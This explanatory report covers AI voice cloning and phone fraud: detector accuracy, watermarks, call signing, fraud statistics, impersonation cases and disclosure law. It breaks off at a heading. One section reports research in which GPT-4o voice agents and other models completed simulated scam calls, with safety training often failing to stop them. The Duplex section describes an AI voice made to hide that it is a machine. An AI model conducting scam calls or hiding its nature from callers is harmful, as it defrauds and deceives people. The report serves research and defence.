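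*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, reports the test closest to a fraudulent bank call. Eighty participants improvised genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, using whichever voice generators they liked. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of real speech was wrongly flagged, the researchers' preferred detector missed 11.8 percent of the fakes that participants fed directly into the phone and 23.7 percent of those they played through a loudspeaker.

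That detector was trained on synthetic speech that the researchers had passed through real phone calls. Adding this kind of speech to the training data improved detection more than choosing a larger model did. The calls were role-play, so the results don't show how well a detector would work against experienced criminals. Podonos has also released telephone versions of its clips, but as of its October release it had published no results for them.

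### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a telephone company screens one million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95 percent of the clones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other calls. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are correct. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured how many calls use a cloned voice.

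The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision, which, as with OpenAI's voice classifier, depends on how common the target is. If a share p of calls use a clone, and the detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When clones are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the catch rate r. Catching every clone would add only five correct alarms to the 95. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, which the leading detector achieved on Podonos's clean clips, would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

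The company could also screen only suspicious calls, such as those in which an unfamiliar caller asks for an urgent payment. Suppose it picks out 10,000 such calls, including 80 of the 100 clones.

| What the company screens | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Clones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| All calls, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 5 |
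| 10,000 suspicious calls, 1% false-alarm rate | 76 | 99 | 43% | 24 |

Now nearly half the alarms are correct, and a person could follow up all 175 of them. But 24 clones get through instead of five, most of them because the company never checked the call. The company also needs a way to pick out the suspicious calls, and if that means analysing what people say, it must listen to far more than 10,000 conversations.

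A correct alarm shows only that the voice is synthetic. Some honest callers use synthetic speech because of a disability, and a fraudster who speaks in their own voice will not set off the detector. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) therefore recommends using detectors to prompt further checks rather than as the main control on payments or log-ins. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, add that even a perfect detector won't prevent fraud if the victim ignores the warning or gets it after paying. They propose judging a defence by the share of attacks it stops before the victim complies and the share of honest calls it leaves alone.

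### What an audio watermark can establish

An audio watermark avoids much of the guesswork, because the generator adds it on purpose. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from GPT-Live now carries Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, both in ChatGPT Voice and in products that developers build on GPT-Live. Anyone can check a supported audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool, and organisations can build the same check into their own software.

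If the tool finds the mark, that is strong evidence that the audio came from an OpenAI system. This would help a journalist or a court assess a recorded confession that someone had faked with ChatGPT. It is less useful to someone answering a phone call, because the tool checks files rather than live speech. OpenAI's announcement also gives no figures on how well the mark survives a telephone line or a loudspeaker.

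If the tool finds no watermark, the listener has learned very little. The voice may be human, or it may come from another company's service or a downloaded model such as Qwen3-TTS, whose users choose whether to add a watermark. OpenAI limits ChatGPT to preset voices, so most audio with its watermark will not be a clone of anybody, and the clones that fraudsters make elsewhere will usually lack that watermark. Treating unmarked audio as genuine would therefore help fraudsters.

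### Voice log-in at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice to access their accounts. The banks' speaker verification software accepts a caller who sounds similar enough to a stored recording, and developers of cloning systems try to maximise this kind of similarity. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's system would probably accept even some clones that human listeners hear as a different person.

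In November 2026, more than two years after OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, Tang and Groh still described it as widely used to protect financial accounts. Banks have also begun to buy deepfake detectors, according to Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells them. ASVspoof 5 has a separate track for systems that check both that the voice matches and that it is not synthetic.

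Delgado and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of what a detector adds to a voice match. If a clone can pass the voice match and the fraudster plays it through a loudspeaker, about 24 attempts in 100 would get past the detector. The bank would also challenge one genuine customer in every hundred. If attempts were independent, three calls would give the fraudster a 56 percent chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that recognises one generator will probably recognise it again, but the fraudster can switch to another. Even with a detector, a voice match is therefore too weak to authorise a payment on its own. It does less harm where it unlocks only minor services and the customer must approve transfers another way, such as in the bank's app.

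### Checks that do not depend on the sound

The most dependable checks work equally well however good the clone is. One is to hang up and call the person or bank on a number the listener already has, which moves the conversation to a line the fraudster usually doesn't control. The number displayed on the incoming call is not a safe substitute, because callers can fake it.

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a fraud that the victim uncovered by ringing her daughter, but only after she had sent money. In May 2026 a man rang Deborah Del Mastro in California, told her that a drug cartel had taken her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter did not appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro rang her and learned that she had been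 at work all along. A call in the first minute would have exposed the lie, but the man had ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house immediately, the kind of pressure fraudsters use to keep victims from checking.

The other check is a secret word that family members agree on in advance. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommended it to Arshad. The person asking for help should have to say the word, since a relative who says it first gives it away. Unlike ringing back, this check works even when the real person can't answer their phone. But people have to remember the word while frightened, and a caller can claim to be too upset or injured to recall it. A question that only the real person could answer needs less preparation. Ho and colleagues report that an employee used such a question to stop an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari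 executive.

The evidence that people use these checks comes from individual cases like these, which don't show how many families have agreed on a word or how many of those remember to ask for it during a frightening call. A company can require staff to ring back on a number from its own records before making any large payment, whoever seems to be asking, so that even an employee who suspects nothing makes the call.

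## What does the record of telephone fraud show about AI voices?

Callers posed as relatives, bank staff and police officers long before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. Judging what AI has added requires comparing today's fraud with what those callers managed without it.

### Impostor calls before voice cloning

In the best-known version, the "grandparent" call, a sobbing caller says "Grandma, it's me" and the victim supplies the name. The caller then claims to be under arrest or injured and to need money at once. The crying and a bad line serve as excuses for why the voice sounds wrong. An accomplice posing as a lawyer or police officer often takes over before the victim can ask many questions. The fraud worked without voice cloning, though a cloned voice makes the excuses unnecessary.

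The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, counts such calls as impostor scams, a wider category for scams in which someone pretends to be a trusted person, company or public body. In 2025, impostor scams were the most reported type of fraud for the ninth year in a row, according to the FTC (2026). The run therefore began in 2017, several years before people could clone a stranger's voice with only a website and a short clip.

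The telephone network made impersonation easier. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robocalls* why callers can fake the number that the recipient sees. SS7, a signalling protocol from 1970 that still sets up many calls, has no built-in check of the caller's number because phone companies assumed that only trusted companies would connect to one another. SIP, the usual protocol for internet calls, has no such check either. This lets a business display its main number on calls from any desk, but it also lets a fraudster display a bank's number, a practice known as caller ID spoofing.

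Internet calling also made fraud cheap. Software can dial numbers automatically, and unanswered calls cost nothing. Robocalls play recorded or artificial speech. Some are useful, such as school closure notices, but a fraudulent campaign can play one recording to everybody and use human staff only for the few people who press a key or call back. Altwlkany and colleagues monitored more than 100,000 phone numbers for nine months and collected 8.7 million call records. They found robocalls on every inhabited continent, but the problem was far worse in the United States.

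### How phone networks sign calls

In late 2019 Congress told American phone companies to adopt a system for catching false numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, issued the detailed requirement in an order that the Federal Register (2020) published the following April, and began enforcing it on June 30, 2021. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes what happens to a typical call:

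1. A customer dials, and the company that puts the call onto the internet-based network (the originating provider) considers what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. The provider writes the calling number and a confidence level, A, B or C, into a small digital token, and signs the token with a secret key.
3. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, along with the address of a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
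4. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to check that the token is genuine.
5. The company combines the result with other signs of fraud to decide whether to block the call, label it or simply let it ring.

To sign calls, a provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. The certificate shows which company signed, but the confidence level is only that company's claim. TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software to phone companies, publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive. The table lists the three levels with the robocall rates from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

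| Level | What the originating provider asserts | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It cannot meet those conditions, for example because it is passing on a call from abroad | 7.8% |

Even a correct A-level signature doesn't verify who is speaking, because the provider signs the call while setting it up, before anyone speaks. A fraudster who rents a number and plays a cloned voice over it can properly receive an A. A genuine call from a daughter in trouble abroad may get a C if she uses a borrowed phone.

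### Has call signing reduced fraud?

Many signatures never reach the recipient's phone company, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks and a call loses its signature when it crosses an older link (*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*, 2025). *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reported that providers signed nearly 70 percent of outgoing internet calls, but that only 15 to 24 percent of calls reached the recipient's company with a valid signature. In August 2026 TransNexus found signatures on 54.8 percent of calls, its highest figure so far. TNS (2025), another vendor of call-screening services, found a higher rate among the largest American phone companies, with verified signatures on 84 percent of the traffic between them in the first half of 2025.

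Providers also give high levels to calls that don't qualify for them. The FCC cites an analysis by the American Bankers Association of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is wrong, since the caller had no right to the number. Some of this comes from carelessness or confusion about the rules, but providers also earn money from the volume of calls they carry, so they have little reason to question a customer who makes many.

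The levels still carry some information. In TransNexus's data, a C-level call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are about four times as common, so nearly as many robocalls arrive with an A as with a C. A phone company that trusted every A-level call would let many robocalls through.

The number of robocalls has changed little. Telecompetitor reports that YouMail, a call-blocking company, has estimated between 50 and 55 billion a year in the United States for five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025. By July 2026 the twelve-month total had fallen to 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Complaints dropped much further. The FTC received 3.43 million complaints about robocalls in fiscal year 2021 and 1.10 million in 2024, but the number rose to 1.60 million in 2025. Better call blocking and people giving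 up on complaining could each explain part of the drop, so neither the call estimates nor the complaint counts isolate the effect of signatures.

Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that the system has, "frankly, not been effective". The FCC found in 2022 that it was effective as designed, provided that phone companies applied it properly. The disagreement is partly about how to measure effectiveness. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for phone companies, note that the FCC chose to judge the system by how well it authenticates caller ID. The system could meet that standard perfectly and still let fraudsters call from numbers they have legitimately rented.

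The FCC now wants to put more pressure on the companies that let the calls in. In May 2026 it proposed that every provider investigate the companies from which it accepts traffic and meet specific conditions before assigning an A. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80 percent of illegal calls to 25 carriers, so cutting off a few companies could reduce those calls more than further improvements to the signatures would. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted on November 19 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. None of these measures depends on whether the voice is human, so a better clone won't defeat them.

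### What the FBI and the FTC count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million out of about $20.9 billion across all complaints. Victims aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

share of all losses = $893 million / $20,877 million ≈ 4.3%

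mean loss = $893,346,472 / 22,364 ≈ $40,000

The mean loss for all complaints was $20,699, so complaints that mention AI involved nearly twice as much money on average. Most of the difference comes from investment scams, which are unusually expensive with or without AI and made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Without them, the mean is about $18,000 for complaints that mention AI and $13,000 for complaints in general.

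The category also covers much more than voice. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, including those about written chats, fake profiles and doctored videos. The label doesn't mean that an investigator confirmed AI was used.

| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
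| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into making a payment, usually through a hacked or imitated email account but sometimes by phone. The FBI's full list of AI-related losses by type adds up to only $799 million, from 13,496 complaints, so the shares are approximate. Still, AI appears least often in the frauds that depend most on posing as a colleague, a technician or an official, and most often in investment fraud, where offenders use it to write to thousands of people at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

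The closest figure for losses to cloned family voices is the FBI's entry for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, about 0.6 percent of the AI-related total. The $30 million reported for business email compromise may also include some losses to cloned voices, but the FBI does not separate these from losses to AI-written emails.

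The FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2025. People posing as businesses, above all banks, took nearly $1 billion of it, and people posing as government agencies took about $920 million. The category covers impostor scams using any technology, including text, email and social media. Altwlkany and colleagues, who also use FTC data, put losses to telephone fraud at $1.1 billion, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any means of contact. These totals overlap with one another and with the FBI's, so they can't be added together. For scale, the FBI's $5 million for distress scams is less than half a percent of the FTC's telephone figure.

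### How far to trust the counts

Most victims never file a complaint. Greisman, an FTC official, testified that reported losses are "just a fraction" of the real ones (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2026). A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance (cited in Arshad) estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the FTC. In the survey, 12 percent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, while only about 2 percent of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI.

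Neither percentage can be better than the victims' own knowledge, and the listening experiments suggest that victims often can't tell. Barrington and colleagues' listeners recognised 61 percent of clones but also took 33 percent of real voices for AI. Suppose fraud victims were equally accurate, and a share p of the voices they heard were clones. The share of victims reporting a clone would be:

reported share = 0.61p + 0.33(1 − p)

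A third of victims would report a clone even if no caller used one, and the share would rise only to 39 percent if a fifth of callers did. Real victims will make different mistakes, and many never consider whether the voice was cloned. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. But someone who mistook a stranger for their own child, and has since read about voice cloning, may wrongly conclude that the voice was cloned.

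### Three impersonations

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had the message recorded in advance. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, signed 3,978 of them at level A, relying on its customer's statement that it had a right to the numbers. Those calls therefore reached the recipients' phone companies with valid signatures, even though the voice and number were false.

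Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay a $1 million penalty, and the FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. Both cases were based on the caller ID, so the FCC could have brought nearly the same cases if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

The 2025 impersonations of senior US officials targeted far fewer people. On May 15 the FBI warned that someone was sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the officials' names, many of them to other current or former officials, to get into the recipients' accounts. In July a State Department cable described an impostor who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at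 least two of them. Officials told reporters the attempts had failed, and did not publicly name a culprit.

The FBI issued another warning on December 19, saying that the impersonations were continuing. The $7 million in AI-related losses to government impersonation is a poor measure of the damage, because an impostor who wants access to a minister's messages may never ask for money.

In the third case, a false kidnapping in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico. She told ABC7 News that she had heard her daughter "having an absolute panic attack" before the sound cut off. The police in Martinez, California, are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect to get her money back. Her loss is well documented, but Arshad presents the voice as a clone without offering a recording, forensic analysis or confession to support this. Del Mastro's certainty is weak evidence because people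 readily accept imitations, and a few seconds of another woman crying might have been enough to convince her.

None of these impersonators needed a machine that could hold a conversation. Voters heard a recording, the officials' contacts received messages, and Del Mastro heard only a short burst of crying. One-way audio suits an impersonator because the listener can't ask questions.

Business losses can be far larger. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call on which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were fakes. The employee suspected fraud at first but set the doubts aside because the people on the call looked and sounded familiar. The case shows that live fakes can work, but not how much the voices contributed beyond the faces.

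### Experiments with automated callers

In 2024 Fang, Bowman and Kang, of the University of Illinois, tested whether software can conduct an entire scam call. Their voice agents, built with GPT-4o, completed 36 percent of simulated scams, at an average cost of about 75 cents per success. The researchers played the victims themselves and cooperated with the caller, so the result doesn't show how many people would comply.

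The same year, Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, a system that spoke to members of the public. About half of its 240 participants gave away sensitive information. Bhatti and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence that automated telephone fraud is feasible on a large scale. That seems right, but the participants were in a controlled study with none of their own savings at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their bank details.

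Badhe's *ScamAgents* (2025) is more recent but answers a narrower question. It tested models in simulated scam conversations with no human victims, and the most successful model completed 74 percent of them. A conversation counted as complete if the model achieved four set goals without refusing or breaking down, so the figure mostly measures how often the model's safety training failed to stop it.

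All these systems are older than GPT-Live and the other full-duplex models of 2026, so the results probably understate how naturally an automated caller can now talk. They also provide little evidence of the success rate among people who answer an unexpected call and could lose real money.

### Does AI make calls more successful or more numerous?

The money lost to fraudulent calls depends on three things:

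losses = number of calls × share that succeed × average loss

Call volume gives the least support for an AI-driven surge. YouMail's annual total stayed between 50 and 55 billion calls during the five years in which convincing synthetic speech became cheap. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a 15.6 percent rise in scam and telemarketing calls in 2025 and argue that AI has made such calls easier to produce. But dialling was already so cheap that a better voice would hardly change how many numbers a fraudster can ring.

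AI could save fraudsters much more on the conversation that follows a recorded call. A recording can't answer questions, so somebody has to talk to each person who responds. Much of the investment fraud that the FBI describes comes from criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do this work. If a voice agent replaced these workers, the number of calls might stay the same, so a count of robocalls wouldn't show the change.

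The costs suggest that automated fraud would be profitable. If real victims were a thousand times harder to deceive than the cooperative ones in the Illinois experiment, each success would cost about $750 instead of 75 cents, still less than half the median telephone loss of $1,835. The factor of a thousand is only an assumption, and the fraudster would also have to pay for phone numbers and for moving the stolen money. But the price of running the model is unlikely to be what limits automated fraud.

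It is harder to establish whether a cloned voice raises the share of calls that succeed. It very plausibly does when the victim knows the person being imitated, since listeners accept good clones as the same speaker most of the time. Measuring the effect would require comparing real fraudulent calls that used a clone with similar calls that did not, and none of the agencies collects data in that form. The median telephone loss rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025, partly because of inflation. But that figure measures only how much victims lose, so it could rise even if fewer people fell for the calls.

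The wider fraud trends don't suggest a shift towards voice scams either. Reported losses to impostor scams grew by nearly 20 percent in 2025, more slowly than losses to fraud of all kinds, which grew by about 25 percent. Reports of government impostors rose by 40 percent, but the FTC attributes part of that to messages about unpaid road tolls, many of which arrive as texts. According to the FTC, phone calls fell from the second most common means of contact in fraud reports in 2024 to the third in 2025, behind texts and email. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) shows the steepest growth on social media, where losses are eight times as high as in 2020.

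Japan is a possible exception. Losses there from telephone and social media fraud in the first half of 2025 were 2.6 times those of a year earlier, and the share of fraudulent calls coming from abroad rose from about 70 to 80 percent. Altwlkany and colleagues note that translation and speech software lets criminals produce messages in languages they don't understand, which could matter more in Japan than in countries where many foreign fraudsters already speak the language. But Japanese-speaking criminals may simply have moved overseas, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

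So neither effect is measurable in the American totals, though totals this large could easily hide one. Impostor losses rose by more than $500 million in a year. Distress calls would have to cost victims about a hundred times the FBI's figure of $5 million to account for that rise, and even if the true figure were ten times the reported one, the difference wouldn't be noticeable in the total. A small national share also doesn't lessen the harm to a family or a ministry that an impersonator has targeted.

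On present evidence, AI has made it easier to imitate a particular person and has probably made some calls more convincing. Most telephone fraud still succeeds without it. The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its 2026 data will allow the first year-to-year comparison.

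## What changes when an assistant phones someone who never chose to use it?

Honest callers use AI voices too, to book a table, remind a patient of an appointment or ask for a vote. The caller has chosen the software and agreed to its terms, but the person who picks up has not. They have no account and no button for reporting a bad answer, and may not realise that software is speaking. Automated emails and text messages also reach people who never asked for them, but the recipient can read them later or not at all. A phone call takes up the recipient's time right away, and they have to answer within a second or two.

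### From Duplex to GPT-Live-1

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, software that could phone a business and make a booking. The staff at a hair salon and a restaurant apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The audience at Google's developer conference cheered, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that Google had hidden the machine and even added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the service, as Fortune (2018) reported.

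Later Duplex calls began with words such as "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." Scientific American concluded that nobody could now accuse Google of deceiving the receptionist. Google had first tried a plainly digital voice, and it kept the hesitations. Privacy International's *Google's AI voice calling assistant raises controversy* sets out a second complaint, which the new opening did not address. Google's servers had to process whatever the receptionist said, and the receptionist had no obvious way to learn whether Google kept it or for how long.

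Google ran Duplex itself, so it could write one opening for every call. Now any developer can build something similar. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced telephone support for uses from restaurant reservations to customer service. Developers can connect the model to outgoing calls through the telephone services Twilio and Telnyx, according to OpenAI's list of partners. OpenAI requires an AI disclosure, but each developer decides how to word it and has to remember to include it.

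Some of these products only answer the phone. Yelp, the review site, uses GPT-Live-1 to take reservations and food orders for restaurants. Those callers did not choose the software, but they did choose to call, whereas someone who receives a call from an assistant chose neither. Callers can also hang up and try another restaurant.

The caller also spends very little to take up the other person's time. The voice model costs five cents a minute, so a three-minute call costs 15 cents, plus charges for the backend model and the phone line. A receptionist who earns $20 an hour spends a dollar's worth of working time on the same call. A patient who makes the call personally also gives up three minutes, which discourages unnecessary calls, but using software removes most of that restraint.

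### Did a robotic voice protect people?

In October 2026 the payments company Block presented a full-duplex model trained only on recorded human conversation, with no text. In the clips accompanying *Dessa*, the model laughs mid-sentence, supplies a film title the other speaker has forgotten, and gasps "oh my god" under its breath. It also murmurs "yeah" and "got it" while the other person talks. The model runs on a powerful laptop and develops its own voice and personality.

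Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argued that people could once tell instantly from an artificial voice that nobody was there, and that Dessa removes one of the last easy ways to know who or what is calling. He granted that older people might find an automated health line easier to use if it talked naturally. But the warmth that reassures an elderly caller would also make her less wary if a fraudster were using the voice.

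The claim is only partly right. Early synthesisers sounded robotic because engineers couldn't yet do better. The sound helped people recognise when they were conversing with a machine, so they could decide how much to tell it and how far to rely on its answers. But it didn't protect them from human impostors or reveal that nobody was on the line when a robocall played a recording of a real person.

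Most of that protection was gone before Dessa appeared, since listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study already mistook many synthetic voices for human. But those listeners heard only single sentences. On a real call, long pauses or talking on when interrupted could still reveal an assistant, though full-duplex models remove many of those clues. Block chose its own recordings and did not publish a test on people who didn't know what they were hearing, so it isn't clear how many would mistake Dessa for a person.

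Block makes its own safety argument, that a voice assistant unable to hear pain in someone's voice may keep talking. This is a good reason to build a model that hears emotion but a weaker reason to build one that gasps and giggles, since a model could notice distress and respond in a voice that nobody would mistake for a person's. Block calls Dessa a research preview and has invited a small group of safety researchers to look for risks it has missed.

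### The proposal to make AI speech sound robotic

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, want AI voices to sound robotic again so that listeners can recognise them as machines. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, their article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, argues that every talking AI should pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices in the 1960s (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

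A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a slow, regular wave. One simple way to write the effect is:

output(t) = voice(t) × [(1 − d) + d sin(2πft)]

Here f is the frequency of the wave and d is the strength of the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 percent. The multiplication adds two faint tones for each frequency in the voice, one above it and one below. With a 30-hertz wave, a 200-hertz tone gains added tones at 170 and 230 hertz. These don't fit the natural overtones of a human voice, so the result sounds metallic.

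The effect takes very little computing and works in real time and in any language. Someone who takes over the phone halfway through a call would miss a spoken notice at the start but could hear the effect within a second of speech. It should also remain audible over a telephone line, because the line carries the extra tones that the effect adds to any tone well inside the line's range. Schneier and Raghavan published samples at strengths of 25 and 40 percent, made with a 50-line program. They assert that speech stays intelligible but report no listening tests, so the right strength for a noisy line or a listener with poor hearing is still unknown.

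Schneier and Raghavan accept that dishonest callers won't comply with the standard, but they expect most AI speech to come from the popular services of large companies, which could all adopt it. Supporters can add that a norm makes exceptions easier to notice. If every reputable company's assistant sounded robotic, one that introduced itself as an assistant in a human voice would be suspicious, and a regulator could act on the missing effect without proving an intention to deceive.

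That reply works only when the listener already has some reason to suspect that the caller is software. Suppose 1,000 callers all sound human, of whom 700 are people, 290 are honest AI assistants and 10 are dishonest ones. If the honest assistants adopt the effect, 710 callers still sound human, and 700 of them are people. Listeners who learn to treat a natural voice as proof of a person will be right about 99 percent of the time, but all ten dishonest assistants will fool them. These numbers are invented, but it is unwise to treat audio without a watermark as genuine for the same reason. Under the proposal, people would know much more about lawful calls, but unlawful ones could become slightly more convincing.

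Another objection is that users prefer natural voices, and businesses certainly do. Yelp's technology chief says that callers speak in fuller sentences to GPT-Live-1 and that the system handles more of their calls successfully. But the business or user placing a call chooses the voice, while the person who answers is the one harmed by not knowing that the caller is an AI. A company that adopted the effect alone would risk losing customers to rivals with smoother voices, so the proposal probably needs a law or an industry-wide agreement.

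### What American law requires

The main American law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". According to the National Consumer Law Center, the FCC ruled on February 8, 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. The FCC also wrote that the act allows no "carve out" for technology claimed to be as good as a live agent, according to Retell AI's *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (2026).

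Under the FCC's rules, a caller who uses an AI voice needs the recipient's prior consent for most calls to mobile phones, and must identify the person or business responsible at the start of the call. The rules don't require the caller to mention that the voice is AI.

On August 7, 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the beginning of each call and to mention AI when requesting consent (Federal Register, 2024). It asked whether a special tone or icon should accompany the disclosure, and whether people should be able to refuse a company's AI calls while still accepting its other automated calls.

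The National Consumer Law Center, on behalf of 26 consumer and privacy groups, urged the FCC to require specific consent for AI calls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that recipients should know when they are dealing with AI, but acknowledged that the risk depends on the call. Many AI calls only give the time of a medical appointment, but a conversational system or a cloned voice can do far more harm.

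The proposal has stalled. It was still not a binding rule in May 2026, according to Shankaran (2026), founder of the voice-agent company CallSphere. Retell AI, another seller of voice agents, noted that the FCC under Chairman Brendan Carr had signalled lighter regulation.

In the autumn of 2026 the FCC instead considered loosening the consent rule. The Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked it to let political callers phone mobile users with recorded or AI voices without their consent. Callers would have to offer an opt-out and could call each person at most three times in 30 days. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) explains that this would permit live conversations with a language model as well as recordings.

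The group argued that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the law already allows unsolicited automated calls to landlines. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, warned that a conversational system could make false promises about a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said voters might not know what the system does with their answers. The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the election, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

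Shankaran puts the penalty for violating the existing act at $500 to $1,500 a call, with no cap on the total, so 10,000 calls without consent could cost at least $5 million. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman received a fine of about that size for robocalls in 2020 meant to frighten voters away from postal ballots. Shankaran writes that the FCC has also used its 2024 ruling, and Retell AI reports class-action settlements in the millions of dollars. But the act punishes calls without consent, so a company that has consent can give its name and use an AI voice throughout without disclosing that the voice is AI.

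Some states go further. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The person or company using the bot must clearly disclose that it is a bot. Shankaran warns businesses that the law may apply even when AI only answers their phones. However, the law covers communication "online", so whether it applies to an ordinary phone call is doubtful, and no prominent case has settled the point.

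### What European and Chinese law require

The European Union's AI Act requires the disclosure that American federal law does not. Since August 2, 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where the artificial origin is obvious, an exception that becomes harder to claim as the imitation improves. A crude synthetic voice might qualify, but a voice like Dessa's almost certainly would not.

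The duty to disclose protects the person called as well as the user. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must ensure that everyone who interacts with the system is told it is an AI, whoever is using it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists voice assistants among the systems covered. If a provider can't tell whether its agent will reach a person or another machine, the agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable, according to William Fry, another law firm.

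These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission approved their content on July 20 but left formal adoption until every translation was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The duty comes from the act, so it could take effect before the guidelines were adopted.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic speech, and Mondaq (2026) reports that systems already on sale before August had until December 2 to comply. Software can read these marks, but they don't help a person listening on the phone. Companies that use a deepfake, such as a clone of a celebrity's voice, must disclose that it is artificial.

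Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on August 2. Four months is too short to judge how strictly they will apply the rules to phone calls.

China's labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September 1, 2025, come closest to Schneier and Raghavan's idea. Service providers must add an audible label to synthetic speech at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or show a notice on the screen. The label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The rules mainly address online content, so it is less clear how they apply to a live call. They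 set no fines of their own, and authorities punish breaches under other laws.

### An assistant phones a clinic

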